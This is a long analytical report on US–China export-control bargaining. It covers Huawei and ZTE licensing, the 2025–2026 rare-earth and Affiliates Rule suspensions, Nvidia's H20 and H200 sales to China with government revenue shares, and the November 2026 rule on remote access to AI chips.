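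Between November 2020 and April 2021, as Trump's first term ended and Biden's began, BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei worth $61 billion. *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, a Reuters report of October 2021, took these figures from documents that a House committee had released. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* puts the number of applications received in that period at 169, so BIS approved about two-thirds.

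However, the value of a licence is a poor guide to how much a company ships, because it sets only a maximum, usually over several years, and many orders never follow. Huawei said it bought about $11 billion of American goods in 2018, before any restrictions, so $61 billion in licences would have covered more than five years of purchases at that rate. The licences also covered very different goods. The Commerce Department later said that approvals for Huawei included "exercise equipment and office furniture" and simple parts such as touchscreen sensors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Document* (2024). Other licences covered laptop processors, which caused the most trouble in Washington.

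Republicans in Congress used the licensing figures to press for a stricter policy. In March 2023 Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to BIS that it seemed to deny few, if any, licences for sales to Huawei. He asked whether it had stopped issuing them and whether it would revoke those already granted, according to the committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy* (2023). His complaint was somewhat overstated if BIS had approved only two-thirds of applications in 2020 and 2021. Mobile World Live's *US revoked 8 licences for sales to Huawei* reported that, across all Chinese organisations on the Entity List, BIS approved $335 billion of the $880 billion in sales that exporters applied to make from 2018 to 2023, and denied, revoked or returned the rest.

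### The revocations of 2024

In April 2024 Huawei launched its first laptop designed for AI, with a new Intel processor. Republican legislators took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had approved the chip. On 7 May the department revoked licences held by Intel and Qualcomm with immediate effect. Alper and Potkin (2024), in *US revokes export licences to sell chips to Huawei, sources say*, described concerted pressure from Republicans before the decision. By early July the department had revoked eight licences for Huawei that year.

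BIS can revoke a licence without notice and without a violation, so neither company had necessarily broken a rule. Such licences normally run for four years, and these dated from 2020, so they would probably have expired soon anyway. Intel told investors only that its quarterly revenue would be in the lower half of its forecast range.

The revocations came a little under five years after the Osaka promise. The Intel and Qualcomm licences lasted about four years, longer than the satellite relief of 1992 or 2000 but shorter than that of 1994. Unlike the satellite bargains, the Osaka promise had no agreed end or test of compliance, so it is hard to say exactly when Washington broke it.

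### Why ZTE's relief lasted longer

The obvious explanation is that ZTE had a written settlement, while Huawei had only an oral promise. There is good evidence for this from July 2018. The wider trade deal had collapsed and the first tariffs were in force, and Trump or his officials could easily have kept the ban on ZTE as leverage. But the agreement set out what ZTE had to do, and BIS lifted the ban once ZTE had done it. At Osaka nobody defined which sales to Huawei were safe, so officials could narrow the promise the next day without openly breaking it.

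But the difference cannot be explained only by what was put in writing. The licences that Intel and Qualcomm held were formal documents too, and BIS revoked them in a day. ZTE's first settlement was also in writing, and BIS banned the company a year later. The second settlement gives ZTE weaker legal protection than it appears to, because it says when BIS may activate the suspended order but does not promise that BIS will never put ZTE back on the Entity List for a new reason.

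The purpose of the control probably mattered more. ZTE's ban was a penalty for past conduct, and a company can respond to a penalty by paying a fine, dismissing its managers and accepting monitors. Officials can then lift the penalty and say that it worked. Huawei's listing also began with accusations of past offences, but US officials increasingly justified it by Huawei's ability, as a Chinese company, to build the world's telephone networks and design its own advanced chips. A fine or new managers would not remove that concern, and each time Huawei recovered, the security case for cutting its supplies became stronger.

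This explanation also has a problem, because American officials considered ZTE a security threat too. The House Intelligence Committee had warned about both companies in 2012, and Congress and the FCC later put them under the same restrictions on government purchases and networks. The FCC's measures at least show that officials could act on their fears about ZTE without restricting its supplies. They also restricted Huawei's supplies, perhaps because it was larger and a stronger rival in 5G. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of the written agreement, the reason for the control and the size of the company.

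ZTE's settlement has an advantage worth copying, which is that the American government gains from leaving it in place. The government holds a $400 million deposit, has monitors inside the company and can threaten a ban that ZTE knows from experience would stop its business. Imposing the ban would use up most of that leverage. By contrast, the only groups in Washington with much to gain from Huawei's licences were the companies selling to it.

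### Did the bans speed up Chinese substitution?

Many people expected the threat of losing American supplies to make China replace them faster. Bown suggested, without data, that the threat could have led Beijing to pursue a more aggressive industrial policy and increase its support for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei registered a trademark for its own phone operating system within days of its listing. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although both companies were under American restrictions. Its smartphone sales in the first six weeks of 2024 were 64 percent higher than a year earlier, and it has since become an important designer of AI chips.

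The timing makes it likely that the controls pushed Huawei in this direction. A company that can buy TSMC's best chips has little reason to pay for worse ones at home. But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the ZTE restrictions. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 announced its Made in China 2025 plan, whose priorities included information technology. Some of the progress since 2018 would have come anyway, and these figures don't show how much.

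The substitution was also slow and incomplete. Huawei's phone business collapsed after the 2020 rules and took about three years to recover. Its laptops still depended on Intel in 2024, and its phone maker's licence for Qualcomm's 5G patents was still in force. There is even less evidence of substitution at ZTE, which was back on American supplies within months of its ban. Its profits and survival don't show where its chips now come from. ZTE's near-collapse may have done more to alarm Beijing and other Chinese companies than to change ZTE, but that is hard to measure.

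It is also unclear whether the licences slowed Huawei's switch away from American chips or helped to pay for it. Supporters of licensing can argue that a company able to buy Intel processors has less reason to develop its own. Critics told Reuters that the licences had contributed to Huawei's recovery, since sales of laptops and 4G phones kept the business going while its engineers worked on replacements. Both effects could have occurred, in different products. In phones, at least, the replacement came before the licence was revoked. Qualcomm told investors on 1 May 2024 that it expected no more chip revenue from Huawei after that year. The Commerce Department revoked Qualcomm's licence six days later.

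## What have the United States and China suspended since 2025, and has it held?

Since November 2025 the United States has suspended its Affiliates Rule. China has suspended most of the mineral controls it announced that October, as well as an older near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. All these suspensions were still in force in early December 2026. But China kept the rare-earth licences that started the dispute, and its shipments have not fully recovered.

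In the satellite and Huawei bargains, China obtained American licences by making promises about missiles or farm purchases. This time China also had export licences of its own to withhold, for materials that American factories could not quickly buy elsewhere.

### From rare earths to chip-design software

President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025. Two days later China began to require licences for exports to any country of seven medium and heavy rare earths, some of which go into the magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. According to CSIS, China had passed an export control law in 2020, modelled heavily on the American one, and had required licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and other materials from 2023. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and car plants in the United States and Europe soon had to close temporarily,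 according to The Northern Miner's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed*.

At talks in Geneva on 12 May, the United States cut its tariffs on China from 145 to 30 percent for 90 days, and China cut its tariffs on the United States from 125 to 10 percent for the same period. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. Washington understood this to include the rare-earth licences. American export controls were not part of the talks.

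The next day BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules. The CSIS researchers say China stopped rare-earth exports entirely after this guidance. American officials accused China of breaking its Geneva promise, while China said the United States had undermined the truce with new chip restrictions.

Washington responded in late May and early June by restricting exports of chip-design software, ethane, jet-engine parts and nuclear equipment, and by suspending some licences for machine tools. TTNews described six chaotic days in which BIS told one software company after another that sales to China now needed a licence. Cadence, an American supplier, disclosed that the official reason was an "unacceptable risk" of military use. The Commerce Department also told the ethane exporter Energy Transfer that the gas could serve China's policy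 of merging its civil and military industries, and tankers full of ethane sat idle in American ports.

These security reasons are hard to take at face value. In some cases the department acted without informing other agencies that normally take part in such decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China had used rare-earth magnets as leverage and the United States had to respond in kind. "If you want to annoy us", he said, America could "annoy you back equally".

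In London on 9 and 10 June, the United States agreed to lift the new controls in return for rare-earth licences. Washington was ready to restrict more jet-engine parts, or take further action against Huawei, if the minerals did not arrive. TTNews reported that the long-standing ban on selling China the best AI chips was not up for negotiation in London, although CSIS counts licences for Nvidia's weaker H20 chip as part of the June deal. BIS lifted the software restrictions in early July, after Chinese customers had gone without the software for about five weeks.

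### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce

The London bargain lasted until the end of September. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, putting a company on the Entity List did not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so a listed firm could go on buying through one that BIS had not named. The rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together hold at least 50 percent. If one listed firm owns 30 percent of a factory and another owns 20 percent, the factory faces the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS (2025) said in its press release that the rule took effect immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days.

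The rule extended the restrictions even to the European factories of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, because Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September 2025, and in October Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which left carmakers around the world short of simple chips.

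According to TTNews, American officials had drafted the Affiliates Rule before the London talks and had argued about how to time it to avoid disrupting them. The rule also addresses a real problem, since a restriction does little if a company can avoid it by setting up a subsidiary. It therefore looks more like a security measure that Washington later traded than one created as a bargaining chip, which the ethane restriction probably was.

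China responded on 9 October with its own version of the American system. It added five more rare earths to its control list and claimed authority over foreign-made products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. BIS had used a similar claim over foreign-made goods to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. China also adopted a 50 percent ownership test. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

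Trump and Xi reached a deal on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, lift its retaliation against American companies, buy soybeans, and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. It would also let Nexperia's Chinese plant resume trade. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and new port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points. The law firm Wiley's client alert *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* describes the central exchange as BIS suspending the Affiliates Rule "in return for" China delaying the October controls.

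Both governments suspended controls they had recently introduced. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when the suspension began, and most of China's October rules had not yet taken effect. The most valuable promise on the White House's list concerned older controls. China was to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, so that exporters could supply American users and their suppliers without applying separately for each sale. The White House called this the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023.

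### How the stay works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its Affiliates Rule for one year and wrote the suspension so that the rule would return automatically. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the new provisions from BIS's regulations on 10 November 2025 and was to restore them on 10 November 2026, for an indefinite period.

Five days before that date, BIS filed the extension that runs to 10 January 2027. It has not yet considered the public comments on the original rule, but says it will in future rulemakings. So the rule could return unchanged in January, or BIS could revise it first.

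It is hard to tell how much trade the suspension allows. BIS estimated that it would mean 245 fewer licence applications over the year, a small number for a dispute that closed car plants. The sales that the rule would have prevented are probably worth much more than those applications would have covered, because many exporters who expect a refusal do not apply.

China extended the suspension of its own measures in the same week. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the October controls on minerals and technology, the restrictions on named American firms, some tariffs, port fees and a shipping investigation. The main export controls now stand as follows.

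| Control | Imposed by | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 rules on rare earths and related technology | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 American entities | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
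| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | China | Not suspended | Not suspended |

Reports differ on when the suspension for gallium, germanium and antimony ends. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) said the extension brought these minerals into line with the rest of the truce, which expires on 10 January. But the Commerce Ministry's notice, in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), gives 27 January. The confusion probably arose because China extended all these suspensions by two months, but this one had been due to end 17 days after the others.

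The later date could be useful to Beijing, because if the rest of the truce collapsed on 10 January, China would have a further measure ready to return without a new announcement. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the clause bars exports of the listed minerals to the United States "in principle" and requires stricter checks on graphite. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and manufacturers of military equipment use.

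American arms makers get little from the suspension. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that another clause of the same notice, which bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes, stayed in force throughout.

### Three summits and a smaller promise

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the meetings mostly preserved their existing arrangements on export controls. The American side seems to have settled for less at the first meeting, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House said afterwards that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on processing equipment and technology. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's own statements did not mention a rare-earth deal.

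After Busan, the White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but the May text omitted that phrase. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* and Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* both interpret the omission as implicit acceptance that Chinese licensing would continue. The leaders also created a Board of Trade, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit* describes its business as trade in non-sensitive goods, which seems to exclude most of what either government controls.

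The customs figures support the pessimistic reading. In May, The Northern Miner reported that Chinese exports of heavy rare earths such as yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still about 50 percent below their level in the 12 months before the controls. Some buyers may have stocked up in those 12 months expecting trouble, which would exaggerate the fall. But American officials were still complaining about deliveries in September, well over a year after China had promised in London to approve the licences.

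At the second summit, in Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to extend the truce by two months. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more time to see what the two sides could do on the economy. He said China was meeting its soybean target but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. The leaders left technology restrictions and rare-earth supplies to later talks. The extension keeps both governments negotiating, but two months is too short for manufacturers to plan their supply chains around.

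The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to companies in five countries from which the department feared chips would be diverted to China. The leaders were warm in public. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the Chinese account of the talks promised an action plan for a stable relationship and more cooperation on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

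### Did the new chip rule break the truce?

China said that it did. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying on 17 November that the new restrictions "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the measures departed from the consensus of the two heads of state, and threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on them.

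The published terms give this complaint little support. The only export control that the White House promised to suspend at Busan was the Affiliates Rule, and BIS had just extended that suspension. The chip rule is a separate measure. But the CSIS researchers believe that in June 2025 the United States at least implicitly agreed to hold back new export controls on China. If Trump gave Xi such an assurance, the new rule may well have broken it, but nobody outside the talks can check what was promised, as was also true of Trump's promise about Huawei at Osaka.

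China's conduct suggests it did not regard the truce as over. It extended the minerals suspension a week after the rule came out, several days before the deadline. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, although The Straits Times found no evidence linking the purchase to other events that week. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, told the newspaper that different American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was showing some patience. This explanation suits both leaders, since it lets Xi object to the rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word.

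Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, in the same article, described China as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis before the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027, but these could weaken quickly if Washington enforces the chip rule strictly. The American investigation into Chinese overcapacity is another danger, because it may lead to new tariffs. Courts have struck down the emergency tariffs Trump used in 2025, and China has warned that it may change its own tariffs if Washington replaces them.

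### The charge that bargaining ruins export controls

The CSIS researchers think that such deals damage export controls even while the deals hold. When Washington calls a control essential to national security and then trades it for economic concessions, adversaries and allies have reason to doubt that it was ever essential. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, made a related point at the time of the London talks. According to TTNews, he had no strong view on whether the particular controls mattered, but thought that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China and others would keep pushing.

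CSIS's clearest example is chip-design software. Almost every company that designs advanced chips depends on software from a few American and European suppliers, so the restriction of May 2025 threatened the whole Chinese industry. CSIS says Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies and still felt the urgency after the United States lifted the controls a few weeks later. CSIS gives no figures for this funding, and China had already been supporting its own design software for years, but the claim is plausible. A Chinese chip designer who lost access overnight, for reasons unrelated to its conduct, would be foolish not to prepare for the next time. The United States gave Chinese designers this reason to prepare in exchange for promises about rare earths that China has only partly kept.

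The researchers also blame the handling of licences. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 percent said licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, twice the normal limit, and a third reported waits of more than 300 days. More than half said they had lost business as a result. The survey does not establish that bargaining caused these delays, which a shortage of staff or a change in policy could also produce. The delays matter to the argument mainly because foreign customers may treat an American supplier that waits a year for a licence much like one that cannot sell at all.

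The evidence on allies is weaker. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a trade war game in 2025 in which teams played different governments. Emily Kilcrease, who directs its economic security programme, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* that the other teams "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once the American team put a trade deal first. She wondered how far this would happen in reality, but her example of Japan and the Netherlands is a good one. Washington had spent years pressing both to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, at some cost to their own companies, and they now had to ask how long the American position would last.

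In January 2026 China imposed export controls aimed at Japan. According to CSIS, China's exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent in the first two months, and rare-earth shipments fell by 78 percent. The Busan truce evidently did not protect America's allies from Chinese controls. It may not fully protect American buyers either, because Japanese companies process Chinese rare earths for American factories.

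The last part of the criticism is that bargaining stopped Washington from making new controls. CSIS wrote in 2026 that, since Busan, the United States had in effect paused every export control that could be seen to affect China. The argument about when to issue the Affiliates Rule had shown earlier signs of this. Such a pause does harm if the controls are needed, because technology advances while the rules stay the same. Outsiders also struggle to notice it, because nobody publishes a list of the rules that officials decided not to issue.

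### The reply: minerals, and a tighter rule in November

Defenders of the bargains can argue that Washington had little choice. American factories needed the rare earths within weeks, and opening new mines and refineries takes years. In Lutnick's account of the London talks, China had used its magnets as leverage, so the United States needed something to use in return. On this view, the design-software controls worked, because they helped bring China back to its Geneva promise and Washington gave up only restrictions it had just created.

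This is a good defence of bargaining, but a weaker defence of using that software to bargain. Washington could have relied on ethane, tariffs or aircraft parts, where a false claim about national security would have done less harm to the controls that matter. Those might not have been enough, but the CSIS researchers could fairly answer that threats over the software had their full effect only once, and that China has since taken them into account in planning its purchases.

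The chip rule of 16 November 2026 is stronger evidence against a freeze. It came out a little over a year after Busan and days before a summit, when an administration that cared only about the truce would have waited. The departments under Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped draft it, according to China Money Network, and both men sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. So the pause that CSIS described was real but not permanent. The politics had also changed, since the Republicans had just lost the midterm elections and those in Washington who wanted a harder line on China had gained influence.

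The AI chip rule could still be weakened in negotiations, though. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing now needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the leaders met again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump would then have less than a month before the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls were due to return. If he softened the chip rule to get another extension, he would be trading away a control that his own officials had justified on security grounds, which is what the critics had predicted in June 2025.

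## What has become of the licences to sell AI chips to China?

Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, for sale to approved Chinese companies. The Chinese government has had more say than the US government over how many chips arrive, and it has let in only small batches. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

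In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. The rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test. It now relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is poor for training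 AI models but good for running them.

### The H20 and the 15 percent

On 9 April 2025, five days after China announced its rare-earth licences, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China. The stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) instead describes the requirement as an important bargaining chip in the tariff contest. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. About three months later the administration quietly reversed its policy, as Becher put it in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

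Officials gave different reasons for the reversal. Treasury Secretary Bessent had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths, but after the reversal he called the H20 a negotiating chip that Washington had used in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also said the H20 was part of the deal on magnets. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued on commercial grounds that American sales would keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market.

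The H20 may well have been part of the June bargain, as the CSIS researchers believe, and Bessent may have denied it because he did not want to admit trading a security control. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before the reversal. If Huang persuaded him, China made no concession in return for the chips, and officials had an obvious reason to describe the decision afterwards as part of a trade.

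The licences still did not arrive until August, when Huang met Trump again. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and settled for 15, and that the H20 was obsolete. AMD accepted the same terms for its own chip, the MI308. The payment is hard to reconcile with the reason given in April. Paying did not reduce any danger the H20 posed in a Chinese supercomputer, and if the chip posed none, there was no security reason to require a licence.

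By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied were there. In August officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick had offended senior Chinese leaders by saying on television that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology. Even with the licence restored, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025.

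### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan truce, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the H100's processor and more memory, so its total processing performance is more than six times that of the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

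AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, links the decision to the summit with Xi and to months of lobbying by Huang. The White House's list of the Busan terms had not mentioned the H200, and China is not known to have promised anything in return for it. If it promised nothing, the decision was a concession to an American seller, as Trump's 2019 promise on Huawei partly was.

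In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial with a review of each application for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory below a set speed. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not cause shortages for American buyers, and could ship to China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips.

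The testing requirement served the payment scheme by bringing H200 chips into the United States, where they were subject to a 25 percent tariff on arrival before going on to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they would not otherwise need to enter the country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes collecting this tariff as the purpose of the detour.

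### How many chips did Washington license, and how many arrived?

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In July it approved three more buyers for Nvidia and AMD chips, one of them a unit of ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 H200s. If the other early approvals had the same limit, Washington had licensed about a million chips. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because the department gave its list of applications to Congress in confidence.

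The figure for orders is older and less reliable. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. They placed those orders before BIS wrote its conditions and before Beijing decided what to allow. Buyers who expect a shortage also tend to order more than they need.

Deliveries were far smaller. Nvidia had delivered none by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses" and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Deccan Chronicle in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November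 several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The missing chips were mostly in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase individually. Regulators told buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run so many chips. AsiaOne reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland, but American export rules treat it as part of China, so Washington counts the stored chips as having reached China even though no Chinese company is using them.

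Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. This is probably more than had entered the mainland, so some may be in Hong Kong. But 600,000 chips would have brought in at least $15 billion, so most of the Hong Kong stock must still have been unsold, unless Nvidia had not yet counted the revenue.

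On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions are a sufficient commercial reason, but American politics had also changed. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of a relationship with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

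The Chinese sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre products that quarter, so stopping them cost the company little. With so little to lose, Nvidia is a weaker advocate for keeping the licences than the satellite makers were in the 1990s.

### Can the government sell a licence?

The constitutional ban on export taxes covers "Articles exported from any State". The government may still charge exporters a fee for a service, but the fee has to match what the service is worth. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports of 0.125 percent of the cargo's value, because that value is a poor measure of how much a shipper uses the port. After that ruling, a charge of 15 percent of an exporter's revenue would be difficult to defend as a fee for service.

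If the payment is a fee, it runs into the statutory ban on licence fees, so the government has to show that it is neither a licence fee nor an export tax. Calling it voluntary is a weak defence, because Nvidia and AMD could not sell the chips without paying. A better argument is that H20s made in Taiwan and shipped from there to China never leave an American state, so the ban on export taxes does not apply. Even then, the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which had not authorised this charge.

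The administration never settled the question for the H20. In August 2025 the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it. The government had little to collect because there were so few sales.

The H200 tariff looks like the government's real answer to legal objections to export taxes and licence fees. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Courts have usually deferred to presidents under this law. Customs officers collect the tariff when the chips enter the country, so in form it is neither an export tax nor a licence fee.

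The tariff still resembles an export tax in substance, because it exempts chips for use in American data centres and so falls mainly on those passing through to China. Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods, but the government would collect almost nothing here if it allowed that. Routing the chips through an American laboratory also weakens the argument that worked for the H20, because the chips then leave from an American state. A court might accept the tariff because of its form, or might question why the government charges only for chips that are about to leave.

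The courts may never have to decide. Nvidia is the company most clearly able to sue, and it could pay first and claim a refund later, as IBM successfully did over a tax on insurance for its exports, in a case the Supreme Court decided in 1996. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would be $600 million, although the tariff may apply to a lower declared value. But Nvidia did not want to endanger its licences while it was selling H200s. It now has less Chinese business to protect, but it still needs BIS licences for other countries, so a lawsuit remains unattractive.

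### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import Blackwell chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. The chips never entered China, so the ordinary export controls did not clearly apply. Renting also made the H200 licences less valuable, because Blackwell chips were better than H200s.

The BIS rule of 16 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to stop this by controlling the chips that go into data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement applies worldwide, including when a data centre bought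 its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

Computing power counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between linked sites. The threshold is low compared with the H200 licences. One batch of 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what ByteDance could import, has 13 times as much processing power. Together, the two policies would let Chinese companies own many older chips but make it hard for them to rent even a moderate number of any kind. That could make sense if the aim is to stop them using Blackwell chips, but the rental limit also applies to the H200.

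Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's lawyers add that BIS's claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal can be contested. Much will also depend on how BIS proves what an exporter knew about a data centre's customers.

The rule also requires licences to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in America do not need these licences if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can thus keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power there to a Chinese customer.

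BIS filed the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Trump often threatens or acts against Chinese technology before such meetings. It also gives a domestic explanation, that the Commerce Department was trying to look tough after press reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. In July, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga had already attacked Kessler over guidance that, in his view, let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

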